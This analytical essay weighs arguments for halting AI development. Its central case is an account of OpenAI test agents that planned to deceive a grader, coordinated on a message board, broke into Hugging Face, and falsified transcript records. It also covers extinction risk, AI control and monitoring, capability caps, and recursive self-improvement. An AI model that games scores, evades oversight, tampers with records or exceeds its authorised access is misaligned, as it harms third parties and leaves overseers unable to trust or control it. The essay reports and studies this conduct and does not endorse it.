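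The argument that losing control would lead to extinction requires a further assumption about what happens afterward. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use land, energy and materials for its own purposes and to kill people, without malice, if they could interfere, for instance by building a rival. In a less severe outcome, people could survive but no longer decide anything important. That would still be a permanent catastrophe, so the case for a halt does not depend entirely on extinction.

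### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work through a task on their own, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. By one estimate, 30 to 40% of the benchmark's targets were unintentionally impossible to break into in the way the rules required.

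Afterwards, METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, sent investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an unreleased research model and the rest to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and ran the test without several of the safeguards in its public products.

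On 8 July, agents began leaving one another messages on an internal OpenAI system. About 1,200 eventually took part, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. Their recorded reasoning shows that they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in a forbidden way, so they spent the following days looking for a way to deceive it. No such grader existed, and OpenAI's scoring would have accepted the answers as they were.

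That search led to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents found users' login credentials exposed on the internet on 10 July and broke into the company's systems the next day. About 700 agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to the company's source code, but the change never reached its products. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

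Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Stealing answer keys seems to have been a lesser goal, since many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible.

The known damage was small for an intrusion this deep. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or products, and describes the internal data that the agents reached at Hugging Face as limited. Both companies still had to revoke credentials, and OpenAI had to rebuild a compromised part of its infrastructure. The agents could alter machines at Hugging Face, but wrecking them would not have served their objective. The limited damage is therefore weak evidence of what agents with the same access and a different objective would have done.

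OpenAI had missed several warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations two days later. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. By then, agents had also broken into more of OpenAI's infrastructure, and a different unreleased model had used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Four days later, it found and shut down another version from the same family.

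Similar episodes had occurred before. In May, an agent in a training run could not open some files it needed for a spreadsheet task, and it tried without success to reach the internet for them. Within three weeks, agents in other runs were leaving one another notes and getting online without permission. Wijk and colleagues add that improvised message boards of this kind have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents, so the behavior is probably not unique to OpenAI's research model.

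The investigation has limits that matter for the argument about control. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had around 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that its analysis misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR considers both questions part of a full inquiry, which could take weeks or months, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.

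### How far the attack supports the premises

The attack is good evidence for the first two premises. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' traffic in June and did not grasp its significance. The company wanted to measure skill, but the agents pursued a passing score instead. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical. At least one agent did not join. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* asks for the name of an agent that had called the activity malicious and declined to take part.

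Still, this is a milder failure than the one MIRI predicts. The agents' aims were short-term and easy to understand. OpenAI had deliberately trained them to persist and work together, and those traits led them to exceed a limit that training had not taught them to respect reliably. Concluding that a system would develop a lasting goal that nobody gave it requires a further argument.

The evidence on resistance to correction is mixed. At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts the investigators examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying some entries. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests, and agents that gave a reason always said they were trying to deceive the automated grader rather than people. This is still a concern for developers who rely on such records to supervise a model, because a falsified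 record also misleads human readers.

The agents showed no sign of self-preservation. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn from the attempt. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of those still running noted it, told the others or waited. OpenAI could shut them all down once it knew what they were doing, but it found out only nine days after the first break-in.

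The attack provides no direct evidence about extinction risk. These agents were not far more capable than people, and stopping them by revoking a password doesn't show whether people could stop a system that foresaw the revocation. Neither MIRI nor its critics can therefore cite the attack or the recovery from it as proof of whether a superintelligence would defeat people.

### Probability estimates

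Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction run from well below 1% to near certainty, but they are worded so differently that they are hard to compare. In the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, to debate their estimates over several months.

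| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% |
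| AI specialists (Karger and colleagues) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters (Karger and colleagues) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The medians in the first two rows conflict. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause, yet its median is twice as high. This could happen because different researchers answered the two questions, but it suggests that many of the answers were rough impressions. The survey's outcome includes disempowerment as well as extinction, while the forecasters considered only extinction. Most of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues invited didn't reply, and people who build AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting its effects on civilisation. Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026.

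Joe Carlsmith shows where such a number can come from. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) he divided the argument into six claims and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

- people can build advanced AI agents that plan strategically by 2070 (65%);
- there are strong incentives to do so (80%);
- agents that would stay under control are much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive to deploy (40%);
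- some of the agents seek power in harmful ways (65%);
- this grows until people have permanently lost power (40%);
- losing it is an existential catastrophe (95%).

These figures multiply to about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Treating the first two claims as certain, which is much easier to defend now than in 2022, leaves four figures that multiply to 9.9%. Putting each of those four at 90% would give 66%, while putting each at 30% would give less than 1%. Ordinary disagreements about the separate steps can therefore produce very different totals.

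In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using such figures at all. The estimates rest on personal judgement, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. That is a sound reason not to treat 5% as a measurement, but it does not support a figure of zero, and governments still have to decide how cautious to be given the uncertainty.

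In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. He now rejects the idea that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. The two statements are compatible if his 25% was a forecast of how people would behave, since people can change their behaviour.

### Whether ordinary controls would be enough

Narayanan and Kapoor reply mainly to the third and fourth premises. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while remaining tools under human control. They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. A very capable model has little power until people connect it to bank accounts, factories or weapons, and organisations do that slowly, after a system has worked reliably on less important tasks. A company that deployed an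 uncontrollable system would usually also hurt its own business.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the extinction argument treats alignment as more essential to safety than it is. Engineers make a power station safe by adding access limits, monitoring, audits and devices that shut the plant down when something fails, not by perfecting each component. Narayanan and Kapoor would apply the same methods to AI. Because they regard the catastrophic scenarios as speculative, they favor policies that make society more resilient over drastic policies that would be harmful if the scenarios were wrong.

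The attack on Hugging Face gives this view some support. OpenAI had let many agents share credentials, and its staff allowed a suspicious test to continue. Both are ordinary failures with standard remedies. OpenAI also says the safeguards in its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe.

But the attack also weakens the claim that people will hand over power gradually, as systems earn it. Nobody had decided to give these agents access to Hugging Face, and they took it during a test meant to keep them confined. Developers also use their systems internally before the long process of adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against an accident inside a developer's laboratory.

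MIRI answers that all these safeguards would fail against a system that understood them better than the people who designed them. That is plausible for a system as capable as MIRI imagines, but much less convincing for the next model or the one after it. Neither side can say at what level of capability ordinary controls would stop working.

### Whether careful developers could avoid it

Amodei disputes the fifth premise. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully a developer trains a model, how well it can look inside the model, and whether it is willing, or legally required, to hold the model back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He also expects good practice to spread, because companies compete for employees and customers who care about it. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and reports that rivals took much more interest in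 Anthropic's safety measures after job candidates cited those measures as their reason for turning the rivals down.

If Amodei is right, it matters a great deal who develops the AI, and a government could reasonably let careful companies continue under supervision. His argument is less reassuring about other companies. He writes of a world with many actors able to build powerful AI, and one company's care does not make another company's model safe. Recruitment puts only weak pressure on a developer that believes it is about to win.

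The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks even a cautious approach to AI development is reckless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's position to slowing to 50 when the driver ought to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He criticizes Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. If six more generations separate today's models from one that nobody can stop, he calculates, these waits would delay disaster by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

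Amodei's proposed legal waiting period would be longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Over the six generations Häggström assumes, that would add 12 to 18 months. This simple calculation probably overstates the delay, since it leaves out any other advances made during the wait. But it measures only delay, and Amodei wants to use the time for safety work that would make disaster less likely. Häggström doesn't count that benefit because he expects the plan to end in catastrophe anyway. He concludes that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do.

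Mowshowitz considers what would happen if Amodei's plan worked and developers built a superintelligence that behaved well. People would then depend on systems whose decisions they could not follow, and he thinks the companies have no answer to this beyond hoping to find one with the AI's help. He calls plans that end with AI in charge "handoverism". The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

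Amodei denies wanting to hand governance over to AI. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in full, he calls doing so "a terrible idea" and asks for democratic control. Mowshowitz accepts that this has long been Amodei's public position, but wonders what democratic control would mean in practice. The question is fair because a parliament can't supervise decisions that no human understands, even if everyone wants it to.

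### OpenAI's proposed capability cap

OpenAI's leaders have moved some way towards this objection. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They would therefore limit capability even if developers had solved the problem in the second premise.

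The cap would rise in steps. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. At the first, it would have to show that people can reliably monitor the model. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. OpenAI adds that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and asks every frontier lab to make the same commitment.

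To place the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A lower score means better prediction. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, since e^0.99 ≈ 2.7. A score of 0.69 corresponds to about two equally likely tokens.

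Pachocki set out the reasoning in an essay a week earlier. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the scores at which new abilities appeared in OpenAI's models:

| Log-perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| About 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
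| 0.68 to 0.7 | Unknown; Pachocki expects further abilities |

Nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. Pachocki admits that OpenAI does not know what will appear next and may not be testing for it. He also expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse, partly because models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested. He wants developers to stay within a common limit until monitoring reaches a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

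Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the measure but objects that it covers only pretraining and that scores are hard to compare between companies that tokenize text differently or train on different data. The first objection is serious because, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Nearly all the company's progress in between came from later stages of training, so a cap based on perplexity alone would have allowed all of those models.

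OpenAI gives no number for the first limit, sets no timetable and names no authority to enforce it. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the cap "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Even so, the proposal is closer to a halt than its tone suggests, because a developer that reached the limit before monitoring had improved would have to stop increasing capability, permanently if the improvement never came. MIRI and OpenAI would then disagree mostly about where to set the limit and who should have the power to enforce it.

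A voluntary limit can also weaken a company's competitive position. OpenAI says this happened when it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, summarises Pachocki's position as a promise that OpenAI will hold back on its own when necessary and a warning that it can't manage the problem alone.

### Applying the five tests

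The answers depend on whether a future system could defeat the people trying to control it:

| Test | If it could | If ordinary controls work |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Extinction would reach everyone, and no country could keep it out | An incident may cross borders, but defenders can contain it |
| Remaining developers | One developer who continues is enough | Each developer's failures are limited and repairable |
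| Stage | The danger begins in training and internal tests | It also begins there, but better laboratory security contains it |
| Narrower remedies | Safeguards and access limits fail when they matter most | They are sufficient |
| Use of time | A delay postpones the disaster and may allow a solution | Researchers can do the same work while development continues |

If the first set of answers is right, the case for a worldwide halt is very strong. Under a national halt, developers in other countries could still create the same danger, and a rule about release would come too late. Fear of an authoritarian rival also becomes a much weaker reason to continue, because no government would benefit from a superintelligence that nobody controls.

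Gaining time for research is a less straightforward reason for a halt than the others. Researchers could use the time to study today's models, find ways to detect hidden goals, and build monitors that a model can't deceive, but nobody knows how long that would take. ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), would prevent superintelligence for 20 years, which allows better for that uncertainty than a six-month pause but would be much harder to sustain. Delay has some value even if the research fails, because everyone alive gains the extra years. But the halt could then never safely end, so its supporters would be asking for a permanent ban.

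The attack on Hugging Face doesn't establish the first set of answers. An American company lost control of its agents during a test on its own systems, and American law could have required better isolation, faster reporting and an immediate stop after the June alert. Similar rules elsewhere would help protect foreign companies. The incident supports a worldwide halt only if the same kind of failure in a much more capable system would be impossible to reverse.

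The two sides disagree about that belief. Narayanan and Kapoor would have good reason to reconsider if a system hid a harmful aim from its developers for months, or kept running after they tried hard to shut it down. MIRI would have less reason for alarm if researchers could reliably find hidden goals that colleagues had planted in models, and if their methods kept working as the models grew more capable. Pachocki expects the current methods to become less effective.

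## AI that builds better AI

The faster AI models advance, the less time researchers have to improve their methods of control, and AI systems now do part of the work of advancing them. Amodei gave this self-improvement as his first reason for slowing down when he wrote about it in September. Left unchecked, he wrote, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, "and so must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Anyone who wants to stop it has to decide which activities count as self-improvement, because the term covers everything from harmless routine tasks to a future model that builds its successor alone.

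### From writing code to designing a successor

So far, recursive self-improvement has mostly meant models helping researchers, most simply by writing code and tuning existing software, rather than programs rewriting themselves. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, improved a multiplication routine used in training the Gemini models by 23%, which cut the training time by about 1%. The routine must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, so it would take many such gains to shorten training substantially.

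Agents can also run experiments by writing the code for an idea, training a small test model and reporting whether the idea worked. According to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026), models already do this on their own in parts of Google's research, including testing the hypotheses, and agents directly control some of the computing power reserved for Gemini. Google plans to increase that share, but it has no automatic process that produces the next Gemini. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, credits self-improvement with the recent leap in Gemini's abilities, though a company chief's account of his own products is weaker evidence than an outside measurement. According to Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026), he also promises to keep human oversight because of concerns about losing control.

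Research taste, the judgement about which ideas are worth an expensive experiment, is harder to automate. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* describes a trial in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. They improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. The sample was very small, with only one problem and two human researchers.

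Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads under human supervision. In September, Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though its own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which handles well-defined tasks of a few days while people set the priorities. It next aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). No company claims to have reached full recursive self-improvement, in which a model would choose the research questions, run the experiments and train a successor that would do the same.

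### When the loop speeds up and when it slows down

A standard model from the economics of innovation shows why automated research might lead to very fast progress, or might not. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing. If A doubles, the developer can train an equally good model with half the computing. Let R be research effort. Then, with c a constant:

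growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. At lower values, doubling the effort helps less, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work.

If the research effort stays fixed and β = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the last. Companies avoid this by hiring more people and buying more chips. Once AI does the research, doubling A also lets the company run twice as much AI research on the same chips, so R is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

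Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. With β = 1, that is 0.87 times as long if λ is 1.2, and 1.23 times as long if λ is 0.7. If the first doubling takes 12 months:

| Who does the research | Second doubling | Third | Sixth | First five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with λ = 1.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 6 months | 3.9 years |
| AI, with λ = 0.7 | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | 33.9 months | 7.9 years |
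| A fixed number of people | 24 months | 48 months | 32 years | 31 years |

Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 7.7 years for the first row. Physical limits would intervene before then, but the formula doesn't predict when. In the second row, progress slows down, so there is no explosion, but five doublings still take about a quarter of the time a fixed human staff would need. Automated research could therefore transform the field even if λ is well below β.

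### Chips and slow experiments

The model leaves out the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. Suppose research effort R combines AI labour L and computing for experiments K, so that R = L^α × K^(1−α). If L grows with A while K stays fixed, progress speeds up only if α × λ is greater than β. With λ = 1.2 and labour and computing equally important (α = 0.5), the product is 0.6. Each doubling then takes 1.32 times as long as the last, so the case that accelerated without a chip shortage now slows down. Buying more chips would help, but the speed of progress would then depend largely on the supply of chips.

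Training also takes time. Suppose a new generation of models needs six months of research and three months for the final training run. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the whole cycle shrinks from 9 months to 3.6, which is only 2.5 times faster. Developers could respond by shortening the run or by improving an existing model through reinforcement learning instead of starting again.

*Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers diminishing returns, retraining and expensive experiments as obstacles to faster progress, and concludes that none is decisive. It says software progress might become ten times as fast once AI can fully automate the research. The talk attributes about half of recent AI progress to software and the rest to more computing, so a tenfold speed-up in software alone would make overall progress about 5.5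 times as fast. Researchers are also looking for ways around slow experiments. According to Playtech, Google DeepMind's Dream-RSI builds simulators from the records of past searches, so that agents can try thousands of search strategies without repeating all the experiments.

### How much faster research has become

Early measurements of how much AI helps programmers were unimpressive. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI. METR (2026) later estimated that AI made developers from the same group 18% faster and newly recruited ones 4% faster, but neither result ruled out a slight slowdown. The true gain could be much larger, because METR thinks the developers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment may be the ones AI helps most. In a METR (2026) survey, technical workers gave median estimates of a threefold gain in speed but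 only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculates that this implies a researcher's total output has more than doubled, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of research needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. Even if coding took no time at all, they could produce at most twice as much research, and so twice as much useful code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that other work limits research less than this example assumes, or that much of the extra code adds little.

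The best evidence comes from METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main findings, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds the results of alternative calculations:

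| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though it calls that figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists them. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes that METR cautioned that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Employees also reported being about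 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. METR considered this very weak evidence because the answers came from casual polls and described individual productivity rather than the company's.

The "twice as fast" figure is uncertain for several reasons. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two warnings from METR, that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The much lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. Jumps in the rate of progress also have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds an earlier acceleration that seems to coincide with the first reasoning models in 2024, which developers trained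 and used differently from earlier models.

Outsiders also can't check most of the work. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a real danger, but the secrecy leaves legislators relying on METR's judgement. Zvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report.

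Anthropic's own account had been more cautious. Its public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Such a small difference from 2 could matter a great deal if a safety rule depends on the threshold, though it is hardly meaningful as a measurement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that the company's previous risk report did not adequately support its case on automated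 research, partly because it relied on a small survey of staff.

None of this settles whether λ exceeds β. In the growth model, AI would double the rate of progress by multiplying research effort by 1.8 if λ is 1.2, or by 2.7 if λ is 0.7, so the same doubling is consistent with progress later speeding up or slowing down. A rate that kept rising while Anthropic added few staff and chips would be better evidence. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that finding, and its view of the obstacles changed several times during the work. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Benjamin Todd, whom he quotes, projects from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. These projections assume that the remaining parts of the job are no harder to automate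 than the first ones, and research taste gives some reason to doubt that.

### Why act early, and in every country

Advocates of early action worry first that governments will have too little time to respond. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law and set up a regulator, AI would make four years' worth of progress in that time if its pace doubled, and twenty if its pace rose tenfold. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in a few months. Ojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, reads Anthropic's June essay as a warning that governments which wait for proof of full self-improvement will find their institutions already out of date. This is a good argument for building those institutions now but a weaker one for halting development now, because governments could prepare the means to halt it and agree in advance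 which measurements would trigger their use.

A halt would need to be worldwide partly because one developer's small lead over another could become large without either changing its plans. If two developers are on the same path seven months apart and efficiency doubles every 12 months, the leader's software is 1.5 times as efficient as the follower's. If efficiency doubles every three months, it is five times as efficient. The advantage shrinks if progress slows instead. The prospect of a growing lead makes an agreement more valuable to the country that is behind, but it also makes the leader more tempted to break one.

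All this can happen before the public sees a model. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration (Models 2, 3 and 4 in the report) finished training between July and October and were still unreleased when METR published its findings in November. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster quoted by Zvi, points out that the acceleration shows up only when internal models are counted. The executive order that Trump signed in June sets up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before developers release a model to trusted partners, but by then the model may have spent months helping to build the next one.

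### A danger in itself, or a multiplier of others?

A model that writes a better training routine does not itself harm anyone, so one can argue that self-improvement only makes other dangers arrive sooner, and that governments should address those dangers directly. If none of them would justify a halt at the slower pace, it is unclear why their earlier arrival would. Faster research also brings benefits sooner, including better defences.

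The reply is right about where the harm comes from, but timing can decide whether a danger is manageable. Suppose a dangerous capability is 36 months away at the old rate of AI research and society needs 24 months to prepare, which leaves a year to spare. If research doubles in speed, the capability arrives after 18 months, six months before society is ready. AI could close that gap by making the preparations a third faster. That seems possible for repairing software, but much less likely for parliaments, courts and international negotiations.

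Self-improvement could make loss of control more likely as well as bring it closer. As AI takes over more of the research, people understand less about how each new model was made, and a model with a hidden fault could help choose the training data and tests for its successor. This concern applies mainly to research that AI leads, and much less to a programmer who uses Claude to fix a bug.

### Waiting periods and the speed limit

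Amodei has proposed a law that would keep a new frontier model out of research on its successors for 60 to 90 days, a period that an agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic's own experiment uses a 14-day wait. Häggström calculated that the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days of delay over six generations, and he also complains that Amodei won't adopt the longer period unless competitors do too.

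Even 84 days is generous. The company can carry on its research with the previous model during the wait, so it loses only the extra speed that the new one would have provided. If the new model makes research r times as fast as the old one did, a wait of W days sets progress back by W × (1 − 1/r) days:

| Gain in research speed from the new model | One 14-day wait | Six 14-day waits | One 90-day wait | Six 90-day waits |
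|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.8 days | 17 days | 18 days | 108 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 42 days | 45 days | 270 days |

On this measure, Anthropic's rule barely slows development. But the rule would matter more if AI began to improve AI at a runaway pace, because it limits how often a new generation can contribute to the next. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 such steps a year, while a wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei's purpose is to "prevent it from accelerating out of control". The longer wait could do that if each step were small, but it doesn't limit the size of a step, so a developer could still make a very large advance in one generation.

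Enforcement would depend on two definitions. An agency would have to define when a model is "significantly" more capable, or developers could divide a large improvement into many small ones that each avoid the wait. It would also have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, which is hard because a tool for finding faults in a model may also help its developer make the model stronger. Evaluators working inside the company could check how staff were using a new model, which would be impossible for an inspector who saw only the finished product.

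The value of a wait also depends on what developers do with it. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists Amodei's priorities for the extra time as better operations, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. The longer delay to Anthropic's next training run helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Two weeks is enough time to test a new model for known problems, but probably not to invent a way of finding unknown ones.

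Some politicians want to go much further, with bans. Representative Ro Khanna called in September for a pause and then a ban on self-improving AI, in remarks printed in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Casar renewed his call for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control" after Amodei's second essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban on all self-improvement would be hard to draft because AI companies have used models for years for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. A ban on full self-improvement would have a clearer target, but a company could comply by having an employee approve proposals that nobody there fully understood.

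### Would an AI have reason not to improve itself?

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that an AI able to improve itself would have a reason not to, because if a more capable system with different goals threatens people, it also threatens the AI that creates it. Suppose a factory's AI receives credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, and it builds a stronger system with a copy of the same rule. The new system receives credit only for its own clips, so the two compete for steel, and the original is likely to lose. This argument challenges the usual assumption that an AI able to improve itself would do so because greater capability helps with almost any goal.

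Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks whether an AI would choose to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger from a misaligned successor, and aligning a successor with its own goals. An AI that saw the danger before it could solve alignment would have reason to wait. One that could improve itself before it saw the danger might go ahead, as might one that had already solved alignment. He considers the safer orders much more likely, so he predicts that if the choice were left to AIs, progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability. He also argues that AIs could cooperate to avoid an arms race more easily than people can.

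Salib's argument applies best to an AI that acts for itself and tries to preserve its goals. At present, people decide to build the next model and assign the work to the current one. Salib's reasons would slow that work only if the model refused or secretly did it badly, and a model that sabotaged its developer's research would already be out of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed no sign of the self-preservation his argument requires. Salib gives a reason to doubt that full self-improvement would follow automatically once it became possible, but he gives governments little reason to worry less about companies that pursue it deliberately. He also says that other dangers from AI would still need careful regulation.

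### The case against Anthropic's June essay

Critics questioned both the premise and the sincerity of Anthropic's request for the option to pause. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down". The Internet Governance Project, a research group that Milton Mueller co-founded, compared the essay to the 2023 letter and observed that humans were still around and American unemployment was only 4.3%. Neither fact is much evidence about self-improvement, which critics and supporters agree had not yet reached its full form. The group also disputes, in its own research, that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system.

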